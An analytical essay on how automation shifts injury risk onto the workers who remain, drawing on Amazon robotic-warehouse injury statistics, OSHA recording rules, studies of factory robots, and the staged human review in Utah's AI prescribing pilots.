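# How automation redistributes risk onto the humans left in the loop

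## What is left for people when part of a job is automated

Automation transfers tasks from people to machines, but it need not take a whole job at once. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) defines process automation as a company giving a machine at least one task in a process, or one link between two tasks. The company can do this and still keep most of the people who did the job. They do what the machine cannot do, or they watch the machine and are held responsible for its failures. Whether they end up safer depends on both the tasks they keep and the tasks they lose.

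Order picking, the job of collecting the items customers have ordered from warehouse shelves, is a good example. In the older kind of warehouse, each product sits in a fixed place. The picker walks to it, climbs or bends if the shelf is high or low, reaches in, lifts the item out and scans it. *Efficient order picking methods in robotic mobile fulfillment systems* (2019) repeats an older estimate that search and travel take 70% of a picker's working time. Robert Morua, now a manager at an Amazon warehouse near Austin, Texas, told GeekWire he walked "20 miles a night" as a picker.

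Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and had its first robotic warehouse running by 2014. Engineers call this kind of warehouse a goods-to-person system, and Allgor, Cezik and Chen (2023) describe how it works in *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers Enables Humans and Robots*. A low robot drives under a free-standing set of shelves, lifts it off the floor and carries it to a station at the edge of the storage area. A worker there takes out the items the orders require, typically several, and the robot carries the shelves back to an empty spot.

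Robots now do the walking and software does the searching, but pickers still reach, bend, and scan and lift each item. They also still climb, though less than before. When GeekWire visited in 2023, the Austin warehouse had brought in better-designed ladders, and Amazon was about to test a storage system meant to reduce stooping, reaching up and climbing. Automation has also created some new work, because items fall off the moving shelves and somebody has to fetch them. Amazon describes a Californian employee, Gregory Moss, who is one of 25 to 30 people on a shift with a vest that makes nearby robots slow down or change route, so that the wearer can walk among them and pick things up.

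Residual tasks are those left to people after machines take over the rest of a job, such as reaching into the shelves and fetching fallen goods. Risk redistribution is a change in who bears a risk, or in its kind or severity, rather than in the total risk.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Robots can lower the total risk in a warehouse, so that fewer people get hurt and no one elsewhere takes on more risk. Employers usually mean this when they call robots a safety measure.

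The same risk can also move to other people. Pickers at a station no longer cross the storage floor, but Moss and the technicians who repair the robots still do. The kind of harm can change, as when a picker who might once have turned an ankle now strains a shoulder. The severity can also change, for example if workers have fewer falls that break bones but more sore tendons that don't keep them off work. Several of these changes can happen in one building in the same year, so a single figure for "injuries" is hard to interpret.

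Long before warehouse robots, Whipple pointed out in *Redistributing Risk* that a safety rule may reduce a risk or may only shift it to another technology or group of people. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener later sorted such cases by whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Sovacool (2024), in *The low‐carbon risk society*, applies their scheme to solar panels, electric cars and home insulation. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the risk to the technician who now walks among the robots is a risk transfer (same risk, different people), and the risk to the picker's shoulder is a risk substitution (different risk, same people). Their scheme doesn't classify risks by severity, though Sovacool lists severity among the things a decision-maker should weigh.

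A safety measure can reduce total risk and still shift some of it onto other people. Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites official American figures from 1997 showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. On those numbers the airbags were worth having, but they also exposed people to a danger they had not faced before. Wiener adds that workers who strip asbestos out of buildings run a risk, but only the part beyond what they would have faced in some other job counts against the clean-up. The same applies to a picker at a robotic station, whose alternative may be the old walking job or different work altogether. Whipple thought that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk, so one shouldn't assume that redistribution is the normal case.

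### How the United States counts work injuries

American employers keep a log of injuries for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General recording criteria* makes an injury "recordable" if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid. A few diagnoses, such as a broken bone, are recordable regardless. The rule lists every treatment that counts as first aid, including ice packs, elastic bandages and massage. Physical therapy counts as medical treatment. A picker with a sore wrist who gets an ice pack and carries on working is therefore left out of the statistics, but would be included if the same injury were treated with physical therapy.

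Restricted work, commonly called light duty, means that a worker cannot do some routine part of the job, defined as anything they do at least once a week, or cannot work a full shift. Someone who works more slowly and handles fewer items but still does every routine part of the job is not on restricted work.

Under these rules, automation can change how an injury is recorded even when the injury is the same. If a doctor tells a picker in an old warehouse to avoid long walks, the injury counts as a restricted case. The same order does not necessarily create a restricted case for a picker who stands at a station, because walking is no longer part of the job. The supply of easier work probably matters too. A worker with a strained back may move to a desk job if the warehouse has one open and may otherwise stay home, and these two outcomes are recorded in different categories.

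To compare workplaces of different sizes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm’s Incidence Rate for Safety Management* gives this formula:

Rate = (number of cases × 200,000) / hours worked by all employees

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the formula gives the number of cases per 100 full-time workers a year. It works for all recordable cases or for one category.

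A hypothetical warehouse employs 500 people, who work a total of 1,000,000 hours a year. After installing robots, it ships the same volume of goods with 250 people working a total of 500,000 hours.

| | Cases before | Rate before | Cases after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days away from work | 12 | 2.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Restricted work or transfer | 10 | 2.0 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Other recordable cases | 8 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.6 |
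| All recordable cases | 30 | 6.0 | 20 | 8.0 |

The number of people hurt has fallen by a third, but the recordable injury rate has risen by a third because hours worked fell faster than injuries. A company and a union could each accurately cite the figure that supports its case.

Whether serious injuries went up also depends on the definition. The Bureau's worked example counts days away, restricted work and transfers as the most serious cases, and by that measure the invented warehouse got worse, from 4.4 to 6.4. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023), the main study of robotic warehouses, counts an injury as severe only if the worker misses days, so light duty is non-severe. By that measure the warehouse improved, from 2.4 to 1.6. Readers of claims about robots and "serious injuries" need to know which definition is in use.

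### Where the person stands

The picker does the work that automation leaves undone. People can have other roles in an automated system, and two Utah programmes that let AI systems prescribe medicines include most of them.

In the programme run by the company Doctronic, an AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, it passes uncertain cases to physicians. Like the picker, those physicians do the leftover work, but theirs is the hard cases.

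A person can also approve each action before it takes effect. The second programme, from Nolla Health, covers new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. Doctronic's scheme also loosens review over time. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and review after the fact for the next 1,000. A Doctronic co-founder gave Fortune (2026) a somewhat different account, in which 250 renewals are checked in each drug category and a random 10% after that.

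The person left in the job monitors the system while it runs and has the power to stop it. Amazon lists "robotic floor monitors" among the jobs its robots have created.

The positions differ in what a person can still prevent. Someone who approves each prescription can catch a wrong one before the patient takes it. Someone who reviews a weekly sample learns of the error later, if the sample includes it. Someone who monitors the system can stop it only after noticing a fault. Strictly, "human in the loop" means that a person must act or approve before the output takes effect, though people use the phrase for all of these positions. "Overseer" is the wider term for anyone assigned to monitor, approve, correct or stop the system.

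The warehouse and the clinic also differ in which part of the job is left to a person. Vu and colleagues summarise a scheme by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman that divides what a machine can take over into presenting information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and physically doing it. At the picking station, software chooses and a person does the physical work, so the picker bears the bodily strain and gets hurt when the task goes wrong. In Utah, the AI system chooses and issues the prescription, and a person is responsible for spotting mistakes. If the checker misses one, the harm falls first on the patient, and the checker mainly faces blame.

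### The redistribution thesis

Ravindran and colleagues write that warehouse robots may prevent injuries by removing high-risk tasks, but may also cause injuries in the tasks that remain, because the work becomes less varied and faster.

1. Automation removes tasks from a job and leaves the rest of the job to people.
2. The tasks it leaves are not a random sample of the old ones.
3. Output targets rise once the machines are in place.
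4. So exposure to whatever is harmful in the leftover tasks concentrates on the people who still do them.

The first three are empirical, and any of them can be false in a particular workplace. If a machine takes over an entire job, nobody is left at that station who could be hurt.

The tasks left for people are probably not a random sample, since engineers automate what machines do well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial control rooms in 1983. A robot can carry shelves across a flat floor marked with codes, but gripping any of a hundred million different products is harder. In 2023 Amazon said its Sparrow robot arm could handle about 65% of them. This doesn't show whether the remaining tasks are worse for people, because an object that a robot can't grip may still be easy on a human wrist. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution*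 notes that factories often give robots the dirty, dangerous and difficult work, in which case the remaining work should be safer than the average of the old job. Amazon's chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, went further in an interview with Fortune (2019), describing the remaining work as what people are best at, such as problem-solving and common sense.

Rising output is the premise that managers control most. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) says that employers value automation for productivity gains of up to two- to four-fold. According to Allgor and colleagues, Amazon's software schedules work to meet a target rate for each stream of orders and to keep pickers from standing idle while they wait for shelves. Because the targets apply to the flow of orders through the building, they don't show that any one picker faces a higher quota,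 but the system does treat a pause at the station as waste.

The conclusion also assumes that an hour of handling items is more dangerous than an hour of walking. Let *w* be the injury rate per hour of walking and *h* the rate per hour of handling items. A picker who spends 70% of the shift on search and travel has an hourly risk of 0.7*w* + 0.3*h*. If robots remove all the walking and the picker handles items for the whole shift, the hourly risk becomes *h*, which is an increase only if *h* is greater than *w*. The picker also gets through 3.3 times as many items (1 divided by 0.3), and the risk per item falls whatever the values of *w* and *h*, because nobody walks to fetch the items. A warehouse can therefore have fewer injuries per item but more per hour worked.

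This treats *h* as fixed, but it may not be. Walking between shelves was tiring, but it rested the shoulders. If the tenth hour of reaching does more damage than the third, *h* rises as the job loses variety, which strengthens the thesis. If the employer redesigns the station, *h* falls. The Austin warehouse, for instance, has software that directs heavy goods to the shelves between thigh and chest height, where lifting is easiest. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger, and Brookings treats the net effect of robots on workers' health as an open empirical question.

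For an overseer, the quantities would be hours spent checking and errors missed, instead of hours spent reaching and strained shoulders. Restating the premises in those terms is easy, but it doesn't show that they hold for overseers. Vu and colleagues question how far research on nuclear accidents and plane crashes applies even to ordinary office software, and a picking station differs from an AI system's approval screen at least as much as those settings differ from an office.

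## Severe and minor injuries in robotic warehouses

If the redistribution thesis holds, robotic warehouses should have fewer injuries from the tasks machines took over and more from the tasks people kept. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) looks for both effects in the yearly injury records of 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, where workers pick and pack orders, from 2016 to 2020. Some centres had shelf-carrying robots, and the rest were traditional sites. Robots were associated with an estimated 40% lower rate of severe injury and a 77% higher rate of non-severe injury.

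The study classifies injuries by missed days, not diagnosis, so a broken finger counts as non-severe if the picker returns on light duty the next morning. George Mason University, where one of the three researchers works, gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries, and sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems as examples of non-severe ones. These examples probably fit most cases.

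### Sprains and strains at peak season

A warehouse with robots may differ from one without them in many other ways, so simply comparing their injury rates can mislead. Economists often compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, robotic sites might always be more dangerous because they are bigger. Comparing how much injuries rise at each kind of site between an ordinary month and a busy one removes that constant gap.

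Burtch and colleagues used a version with a third comparison, between types of injury. They took periods of very high load, such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale, and tested whether sprains and strains rose more than cuts, fractures and bruises did, and whether this extra rise was larger at robotic sites. Some invented numbers show how it works:

| | Ordinary month | Peak month | Rise |
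|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic site: sprains and strains | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Robotic site: cuts, fractures, bruises | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Legacy site: sprains and strains | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Legacy site: cuts, fractures, bruises | 10 | 13 | 3 |

Sprains and strains rose by 7 more than other injuries at the robotic site and by 1 more at the legacy site. The estimate is the difference, 6. Inexperienced seasonal workers would not produce this result if they had more accidents of every kind, and neither would more careful logging of all injuries in December, because the extra cuts would cancel out the extra strains.

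The researchers found a relative increase in sprains and strains at robotic sites during the peaks. I think this is the study's best evidence that the station job itself hurts people, though it can't separate the effect of faster picking from that of longer shifts. The peaks are also dangerous in absolute terms. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's internal data showed more than 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers during Prime Day 2019.

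The team also analysed thousands of Reddit posts by Amazon warehouse workers, mostly to learn what the two kinds of job feel like. According to George Mason University, people who worked alongside robots called the job "not physically exhausting" and "better than working at a legacy FC" (fulfilment centre). They also described much higher targets, in some cases two to three times the pick rate of a traditional site, and work so repetitive that some burned out and others would "zone out". These workers are not a random sample, and their posts can't be used to measure injuries. Still, they describe a job that is less tiring and more monotonous, which is roughly what one would expect if falls became rarer and strains more common.

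### The break-even point for total injuries

The two percentages don't say whether robots raise or lower the total number of injuries, because 40% of a large number can be more than 77% of a small one. Let *s* be the share of injuries that were severe before the robots came, with the original total set at 1. The new total is

0.6*s* + 1.77(1 − *s*) = 1.77 − 1.17*s*

This is below 1 only if *s* is greater than 0.77/1.17, or about 66%.

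Take a warehouse with 100 injuries a year, 75 of them severe. With robots it would have 45 severe injuries and about 44 non-severe ones, so the total falls to 89. If only 50 of the 100 were severe, it would end up with 30 severe and about 89 non-severe, and the total rises to 119. (Both examples hold hours worked constant.)

From 2017 to 2019, Amazon's traditional warehouses seem to have been close to the point at which robots would leave total injuries unchanged. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of four American labour unions, analyses the injury records employers send to OSHA. The rates in its report *Primed for Pain* (2021) imply that injuries with missed days made up 64% of the total at non-robotic sites in 2017, 73% in 2018, 60% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. If the study's percentages applied equally in every year, robots would have raised total injuries by 2% in 2017, lowered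 them by 8% in 2018, and raised them by 7% in 2019 and 26% in 2020. The jump in 2020 comes from a change in the mix of injuries at sites without robots, and Amazon's policy on light duty, discussed below, may explain much of it.

A total injury count also gives a sore wrist the same weight as a broken hip. In the 50/50 example, robots prevent 20 severe injuries and add about 39 non-severe ones, or about 1.9 non-severe injuries for each severe one prevented. Anyone who thinks a severe injury is at least twice as bad as a non-severe one should prefer the robotic warehouse, even though it has more injuries overall.

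The severity of the remaining injuries therefore matters, and some are not minor in any ordinary sense. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine*, Amazon warehouse workers whose injuries led to missed days or light duty in 2021 spent an average of 62.2 days off work or on restricted tasks. Only about a third of these injuries involved missed days, so many of the light-duty cases must have lasted weeks. In the Center's February 2021 survey of 996 Amazon workers, 74% of those who had been injured said that pain or further injury continued after they went back to work. The Center recruited respondents through Facebook and Google ads, which probably attracted people with a grievance, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentage.

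### What unions and journalists found

Others who studied Amazon's records in the same period concluded that robots made warehouses more dangerous. For 2019, the Strategic Organizing Center reports 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54% more than the 5.1 at non-robotic ones. It compared 46 robotic warehouses with 20 non-robotic ones, all "sortable" sites that ship small and medium-sized goods.

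Reveal, the news outlet of the Center for Investigative Reporting, reached a similar result in 2020 from internal records of more than 150 Amazon warehouses. Its article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reports 14,000 serious injuries at Amazon fulfilment centres in 2019, or 7.7 per 100 employees, a rate a third higher than in 2016. Robotic sites had higher injury rates than traditional ones in every year from 2016 to 2019. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports that serious injuries were more than 50% more common at the robotic sites.

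Part of the conflict with Burtch and colleagues is only a difference in definitions. Reveal and the unions count light-duty cases as serious, while Burtch and colleagues count them as non-severe. Of the 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 3.3 were light-duty cases. Amazon also disputed Reveal's classification and said that the recovery time it grants to workers inflated the numbers, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020).

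But the definitions only partly explain the disagreement. The coalition's charts break the rates down by outcome, so one can regroup them to match the study. All figures below are injuries per 100 full-time workers. The 2021 total for robotic sites is 0.1 lower than the sum of its parts, probably because of rounding.

| Year | Missed days: non-robotic | Missed days: robotic | No missed days: non-robotic | No missed days: robotic | All: non-robotic | All: robotic |
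|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 2018 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| 2019 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 2020 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 2021 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

(The text of *The Injury Machine* calls the 2021 totals of 7.3 and 5.7 "serious" injury rates, but its own chart shows that they include all recordable injuries.)

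The table and the study both show that injuries without missed days were more common at robotic sites every year, by between 24% and 72%. They disagree about injuries with missed days. By the study's definition of severe, severe injuries were 65% more common at robotic sites in 2017, 60% more common in 2018 and 24% more common in 2019, and were less common only in 2020.

### Differences between the buildings

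The coalition calculated its rates by dividing total injuries by total hours at each kind of site, without adjusting for other differences between the buildings. Reveal's figures are also correlations, as Tech Brew pointed out.

The difference between averages like these can have the opposite sign from the true effect of robots. For example, if busy warehouses had 10 severe injuries per 100 workers without robots and 6 with them, and quiet warehouses had 3 without and 1.8 with, robots would cut severe injuries by 40% in both. But if busy warehouses accounted for 90% of the hours at robotic sites and only 10% at non-robotic sites, the average would be 5.6 at robotic sites and 3.7 at non-robotic ones, fairly close to the real figures for 2017 and 2018.

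The study and the table could both be right, but only if the busy buildings were over three times as dangerous as the quiet ones and had nearly all the robots. Differences in size, age and goods seem unlikely to produce both conditions. The coalition had already removed some of the difference in goods by leaving out warehouses for bulky items. It also left out 34 sites where it couldn't establish whether there were robots, and including them might change the results somewhat.

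Comparing injury rates at one warehouse before and after automation avoids having to compare different buildings. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites Reveal's example of the warehouse in Tracy, California, where the rate of serious injuries nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. Rates across Amazon rose by a third at the time. But Tracy is only one warehouse, and reporters tend to pick striking cases.

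Comparisons also get harder as robots spread. The coalition's 2021 data covered 55 robotic sortable sites and only 14 non-robotic ones. Whatever kept Amazon from putting robots into those 14 buildings may also affect their injury rates.

### Light duty and the paper record

In 2018 Amazon introduced a "temporary light duty" programme, which created extra positions for workers too badly hurt to do their normal jobs. The Strategic Organizing Center argues that this moved injuries from the missed-days column of the injury log to the light-duty column. Among injuries that led to missed days or light duty, the share with missed days fell from 78% in 2017 to 44% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. The coalition also quotes an internal email, first published by Reveal, in which the safety director for Amazon's robotic warehouses wrote that extending the policy to all fulfilment centres could cut lost-time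 injuries and compensation costs by 70%.

This is a serious problem for the finding that robots reduce severe injuries. If the programme took hold faster at robotic sites, their recorded severe injuries would fall and their recorded non-severe injuries would rise, even if the injuries themselves did not change. The coalition's rates for 2018 and 2019 fit this pattern. At robotic sites, injuries with missed days fell by 1.8 per 100 workers, light-duty cases rose by 1.8, and the total stayed at 8.9. At non-robotic sites, injuries with missed days fell by 0.3 and light-duty cases rose by 0.5.

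Relabelling alone would also produce roughly the study's headline numbers. If severe cases made up 66% of injuries, the break-even share, moving 40% of them into light duty would raise non-severe injuries by exactly 77%. At traditional Amazon sites, the severe share was 64% in 2017. The match could be a coincidence, and it doesn't show that relabelling produced the result, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell safer work from a new policy on light duty.

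Relabelling can't explain everything, however. It doesn't change the total, which was higher at robotic sites in all five years of the table. A relabelled strain is also still recorded as a strain, so relabelling has no obvious bearing on the peak-season result. I therefore think the evidence for extra strains at robotic sites is stronger than the evidence for a drop in severe injuries.

The programme may also have affected workers physically, since it brought injured people back into the building. In the coalition's survey, 37% of injured workers said managers had pressed them to return before they felt ready.

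### Amazon's own figures

Amazon says that in 2022 both recordable injuries and lost-time injuries were less frequent at its robotic sites than at its other sites, but it gives no numbers. The claim about lost-time injuries is easy to believe, because the two kinds of warehouse had about the same rate in 2021. Recordable injuries, however, had been more frequent at robotic sites for at least five years, so the claim would mean that this gap had reversed.

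The result of Amazon's comparison may depend on which buildings it counted as non-robotic. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, delivery stations, the small warehouses where workers load parcels into vans, had 9.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2020, compared with 6.3 in fulfilment centres. Amazon doesn't say whether it counted delivery stations as non-robotic sites. If it did, its robotic warehouses could look safer even if they are no safer than traditional warehouses that do the same job.

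Amazon has more recently defended its record with figures for the whole business. InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from October, says that Amazon called the critics' findings flawed and out of date. By the company's count, its worldwide rate of recordable incidents has fallen by 43% since 2019, and its rate of injuries that caused missed work has fallen by 70%.

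A 43% fall in recordable incidents is large, and moving injured workers to light duty can't explain it, because light-duty cases are recordable too. But measuring from 2019 makes the fall look larger. In the coalition's data for Amazon's American warehouses, the recordable rate rose from 7.5 in 2017 to 9.0 in 2019, the highest of any year through 2021.

In 2019, Amazon's US warehouses had 5.1 injuries per 100 workers that caused missed days of work and 3.9 that did not. If the worldwide mix was similar, Amazon's two percentages would put the later rates at about 1.5 and 3.6. Almost all of the improvement would be in injuries with missed days, and the rate of the others would have fallen by only about 8%. This calculation is rough, since the mix may differ outside the United States, but it suggests that a company can truthfully report a large fall in injuries while the kind that the study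 links to robots hardly declines.

These figures also don't separate robotic from non-robotic sites. Amazon had more than 750,000 mobile robots in 2023 and has over a million now. Injuries fell as the number of robots grew, but the company was also spending heavily on other safety measures ($550 million in 2023 alone, by its own account). Outside figures show less progress early in the period. The Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023) reports 6.6 injuries per 100 workers that led to missed days or light duty in Amazon's warehouses in 2022, down slightly from 6.8 in 2021 and about twice the rate of 3.2 at other companies' warehouses.

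### Newer robots and an unusual final year

Amazon is right that much of this evidence is old. The study's data stop in 2020, which was an unusual year. Amazon suspended discipline for low productivity that March because of the pandemic and brought back a revised version in October. Total injuries at robotic sites were 44% above those at non-robotic sites in 2019, 14% above in 2020, and 28% above in 2021, after the targets returned. The coalition sees this as a sign that pace drives the injuries. That may be right, but Amazon also expanded sick leave and gave people time to wash their hands and keep their distance, which could have affected the two kinds of site differently. The only year in the table in which robotic sites had fewer severe injuries than non-robotic sites is 2020, when discipline for low productivity was suspended for much of the year.

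The robots have also changed since the study, when they mostly carried shelves and people did nearly all the handling. In 2021 Amazon began testing Robin, an arm that lifts parcels off a conveyor with suction cups. Another arm, Cardinal, stacks parcels of up to 50 pounds into carts. In 2025 Amazon's warehouses in Spokane and Hamburg began using Vulcan, which can sense when it touches an object. Vulcan handles goods on the highest shelves and near the floor, which workers would otherwise climb a ladder or stoop to reach.

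These machines take over some of the lifting and reaching that shelf-carrying robots left to people, so they might reduce the strains that Burtch and colleagues found. They might also leave workers with even fewer kinds of movement, repeated more often. Amazon plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026 and expects to use Vulcan on a large scale in 2027, so injury records that could show the effect on workers are some years away.

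## Injuries and deaths in robotised factories

Factories have used machines similar to Amazon's new robotic arms for decades. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, dates the first robot in a car plant to 1961, when it began taking parts out of a die-casting machine. Most studies find that these robots make factory work safer. The main exception, a study of American states, found that injuries fell but deaths rose.

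### Estimating exposure to robots

Figures on robots come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body of robot suppliers, which reports them by country and industry but not by town or factory. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, therefore estimate how many robots each American commuting zone (a local labour market) has per 1,000 workers from the industries its people work in:

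Exposure = Σ *l* × (*R* / *L*)

Here *l* is the share of the area's workers employed in a given industry in 1990, *R* is the number of robots that industry has nationwide in the current year, and *L* is the industry's 1990 workforce in thousands. The sum runs over all industries. If carmakers have 50 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry has any, a town with 20% of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 10, and a town with 2% has an exposure of 1.

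The team compared changes in exposure to robots with changes in injury rates in the same area, using about 445,000 yearly reports that employers, mostly in high-hazard industries, sent to OSHA from 2005 to 2011. As Brookings notes, employers may have more reason to buy robots where work is most dangerous, which would make robots look more harmful in this comparison than they are.

Economists deal with this by finding an instrument, a variable that affects the number of robots but is otherwise unrelated to injuries. Gihleb and colleagues' instrument combines each area's mix of industries in 1970 with the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries. A bad year for accidents in Ohio shouldn't change how many robots French carmakers buy, so the part of American robot growth that European growth predicts should be free of the feedback. The instrument would fail if something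 else, such as a better machine tool, spread through the same industries on both continents and made them safer. The result held when the team left out electronics, the industry that contributed most to the estimate, and when it allowed for competition from Chinese imports. Injury trends in the late 1990s were also no different in areas that gained more robots after 2005.

A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, or 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers, lowered the recordable injury rate by about 1.2 cases per 100 workers, or 16%. The actual rise from 2005 to 2011 was only 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies 0.33 fewer injuries per 100. Manufacturing accounts for the effect. Subtracting the study's overlapping injury measures from one another shows which kinds of case became rarer:

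| Type of case | Average rate per 100 workers | Change with a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Days away from work | 2.15 | +0.13 (not statistically significant) |
| Restricted work or transfer | 2.04 | −0.97 |
| Other recordable cases | 2.95 | −0.33 |
| All recordable cases | 7.13 | −1.17 |

The whole fall is in injuries without missed days, the kind that was 77% more common in robotic warehouses.

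Some of this fall may reflect how injuries are counted, because a worker whose doctor forbids lifting no longer counts as a restricted case once a robot does the lifting. Hospital records avoid this problem because employers don't write them. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a 10% rise in robots lowered hospital admissions for injuries by 2.4%. But those records include injuries at home, and they are hard to reconcile with the workplace data. The study's estimates imply about 7,000 fewer injury admissions a year but only about 3,000 fewer workplace injuries with missed days, even though almost everyone admitted to hospital misses work. The second figure is imprecise enough that the two could still be consistent.

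Gihleb and colleagues used a German survey that followed 6,228 people from 1994 to 2016. A one-standard-deviation rise in robots in the industry where a person worked in 1994 made that person 4% less likely to have a highly physical job and 5% less likely to report a disability. The effects are small in absolute terms. Reported disability fell by 0.3 percentage points from an average of 6.4%.

### Europe and China

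De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic (2025), in *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, found that a 10% increase in robots was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.066% fewer deaths. According to the American think tank ITIF (2025), their data cover 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries from 2011 to 2019. *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, Reljic's later summary of the work on the International Federation of Robotics website, gives reductions of about 3.2% in the injury rate and 4.3% in the fatality rate, but does not specify the increase in robots to which these figures correspond.

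The two versions give conflicting results for deaths. In the first, injuries fell about 30 times as much as deaths in percentage terms, while in the second, deaths fell more than injuries. A difference in units might explain this, but for now the injury estimate is safer to rely on.

Both versions find gains only in high-technology industries such as electronics, pharmaceuticals and machinery. Low-technology manufacturing, where most of the accidents happen, shows no improvement. *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (Social Europe, 2025) suggests that low-technology firms compete on cost, so they may use robots to raise the pace of work and have less reason to spend on training.

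The effect of robots on safety also seems to depend on worker protection. In the earlier version, robots improved safety in Finland, Denmark and Belgium, improved it less in a group including Germany, France and Italy, and had no significant effect in seven countries with weak unions and little support for the unemployed, such as Poland and Greece. In the later version, which groups countries by the powers of works councils (bodies that represent a firm's employees), robots improved safety where councils share in decisions, as in Austria and Germany, but not where employers only have to consult them. Countries with strong worker representation also differ in many other ways, including how fully employers report accidents, so a sample of 18 can't show that representation is the cause.

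The largest estimates come from China. According to VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025), Luo and colleagues found that one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 0.0353 fewer deaths per 1,000 residents in Chinese cities between 2013 and 2019. That reduction, about 3.5 deaths per 100,000 residents, would be close to the entire work death rate in American states, which averaged 4.35 per 100,000 full-time workers in Ang and colleagues' data. China had more deaths to prevent, but an effect this large suggests that the estimate also reflects other changes, such as stricter enforcement or the closure of dangerous plants.

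The same team's survey evidence is easier to believe. A one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure reduced a person's chance of a work injury by 2.25 percentage points, with the largest reductions among older and less educated workers. Injury risk did not change significantly in occupations that don't involve factory work, as one would expect if robots caused the reduction.

### More deaths in American states

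Ang and colleagues studied 33 states from 1996 to 2010. They used the same kind of exposure measure and European instrument as Gihleb and colleagues, but at the state level, for which official counts of work deaths exist. A 10% rise in robots lowered nonfatal injuries by 0.9% and raised fatal ones by 1.3%. Nonfatal cases with light duty or a job transfer fell most, by 2.4%, while those with missed days did not change significantly.

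The pattern by severity is the reverse of the one in warehouses, with fewer minor injuries, about as many injuries that led to missed workdays, and more deaths. Ang and colleagues estimate that robots prevented about 33,000 nonfatal injuries a year and caused 42 extra deaths. They value the prevented injuries at $1.9 billion and the deaths at between $262 million and $516 million, so robots still have a large net benefit by their accounting.

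The researchers suggest that robots take over some dangerous tasks but bring new risks that workers must learn to handle, and they cite cases in which a robot crushed or struck someone. Their breakdown of the deaths gives this limited support. Deaths involving machinery did not change. Vehicles account for 25 of the 42 extra deaths, and tools and equipment for 2. The official records count some mobile robots as vehicles, but Layne searched the same records for robots and found only 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017, or about 1.6 a year. An earlier government count, reported in IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety*, was higher, at 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, but that is still only about 2.5 a year.

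So if the extra deaths are real, most of them must have happened away from robots. Displaced factory workers may have taken more dangerous jobs, such as driving or construction, which would fit the rise in vehicle deaths. The state totals can't confirm this because they cover every industry.

The estimated effect on deaths also depends on what the researchers adjust for. It is not statistically significant when they adjust only for demographics, and it more than doubles when they also adjust for unemployment, manufacturing's share of jobs and other economic conditions. Robots may themselves change unemployment and the number of factory jobs, so adjusting for these can distort the result. Ang and colleagues mention a study by Li and Singleton that also found an increase in deaths, though not a significant one, and argue that its source, OSHA inspections, misses many deaths. The evidence that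 robots raise deaths is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they reduce minor injuries.

### How robots kill people

Official injury codes have no separate category for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and read each match. Layne found 41 deaths, of which 34 involved stationary robots and 32 happened in manufacturing. In 32 cases, according to the descriptions, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power.

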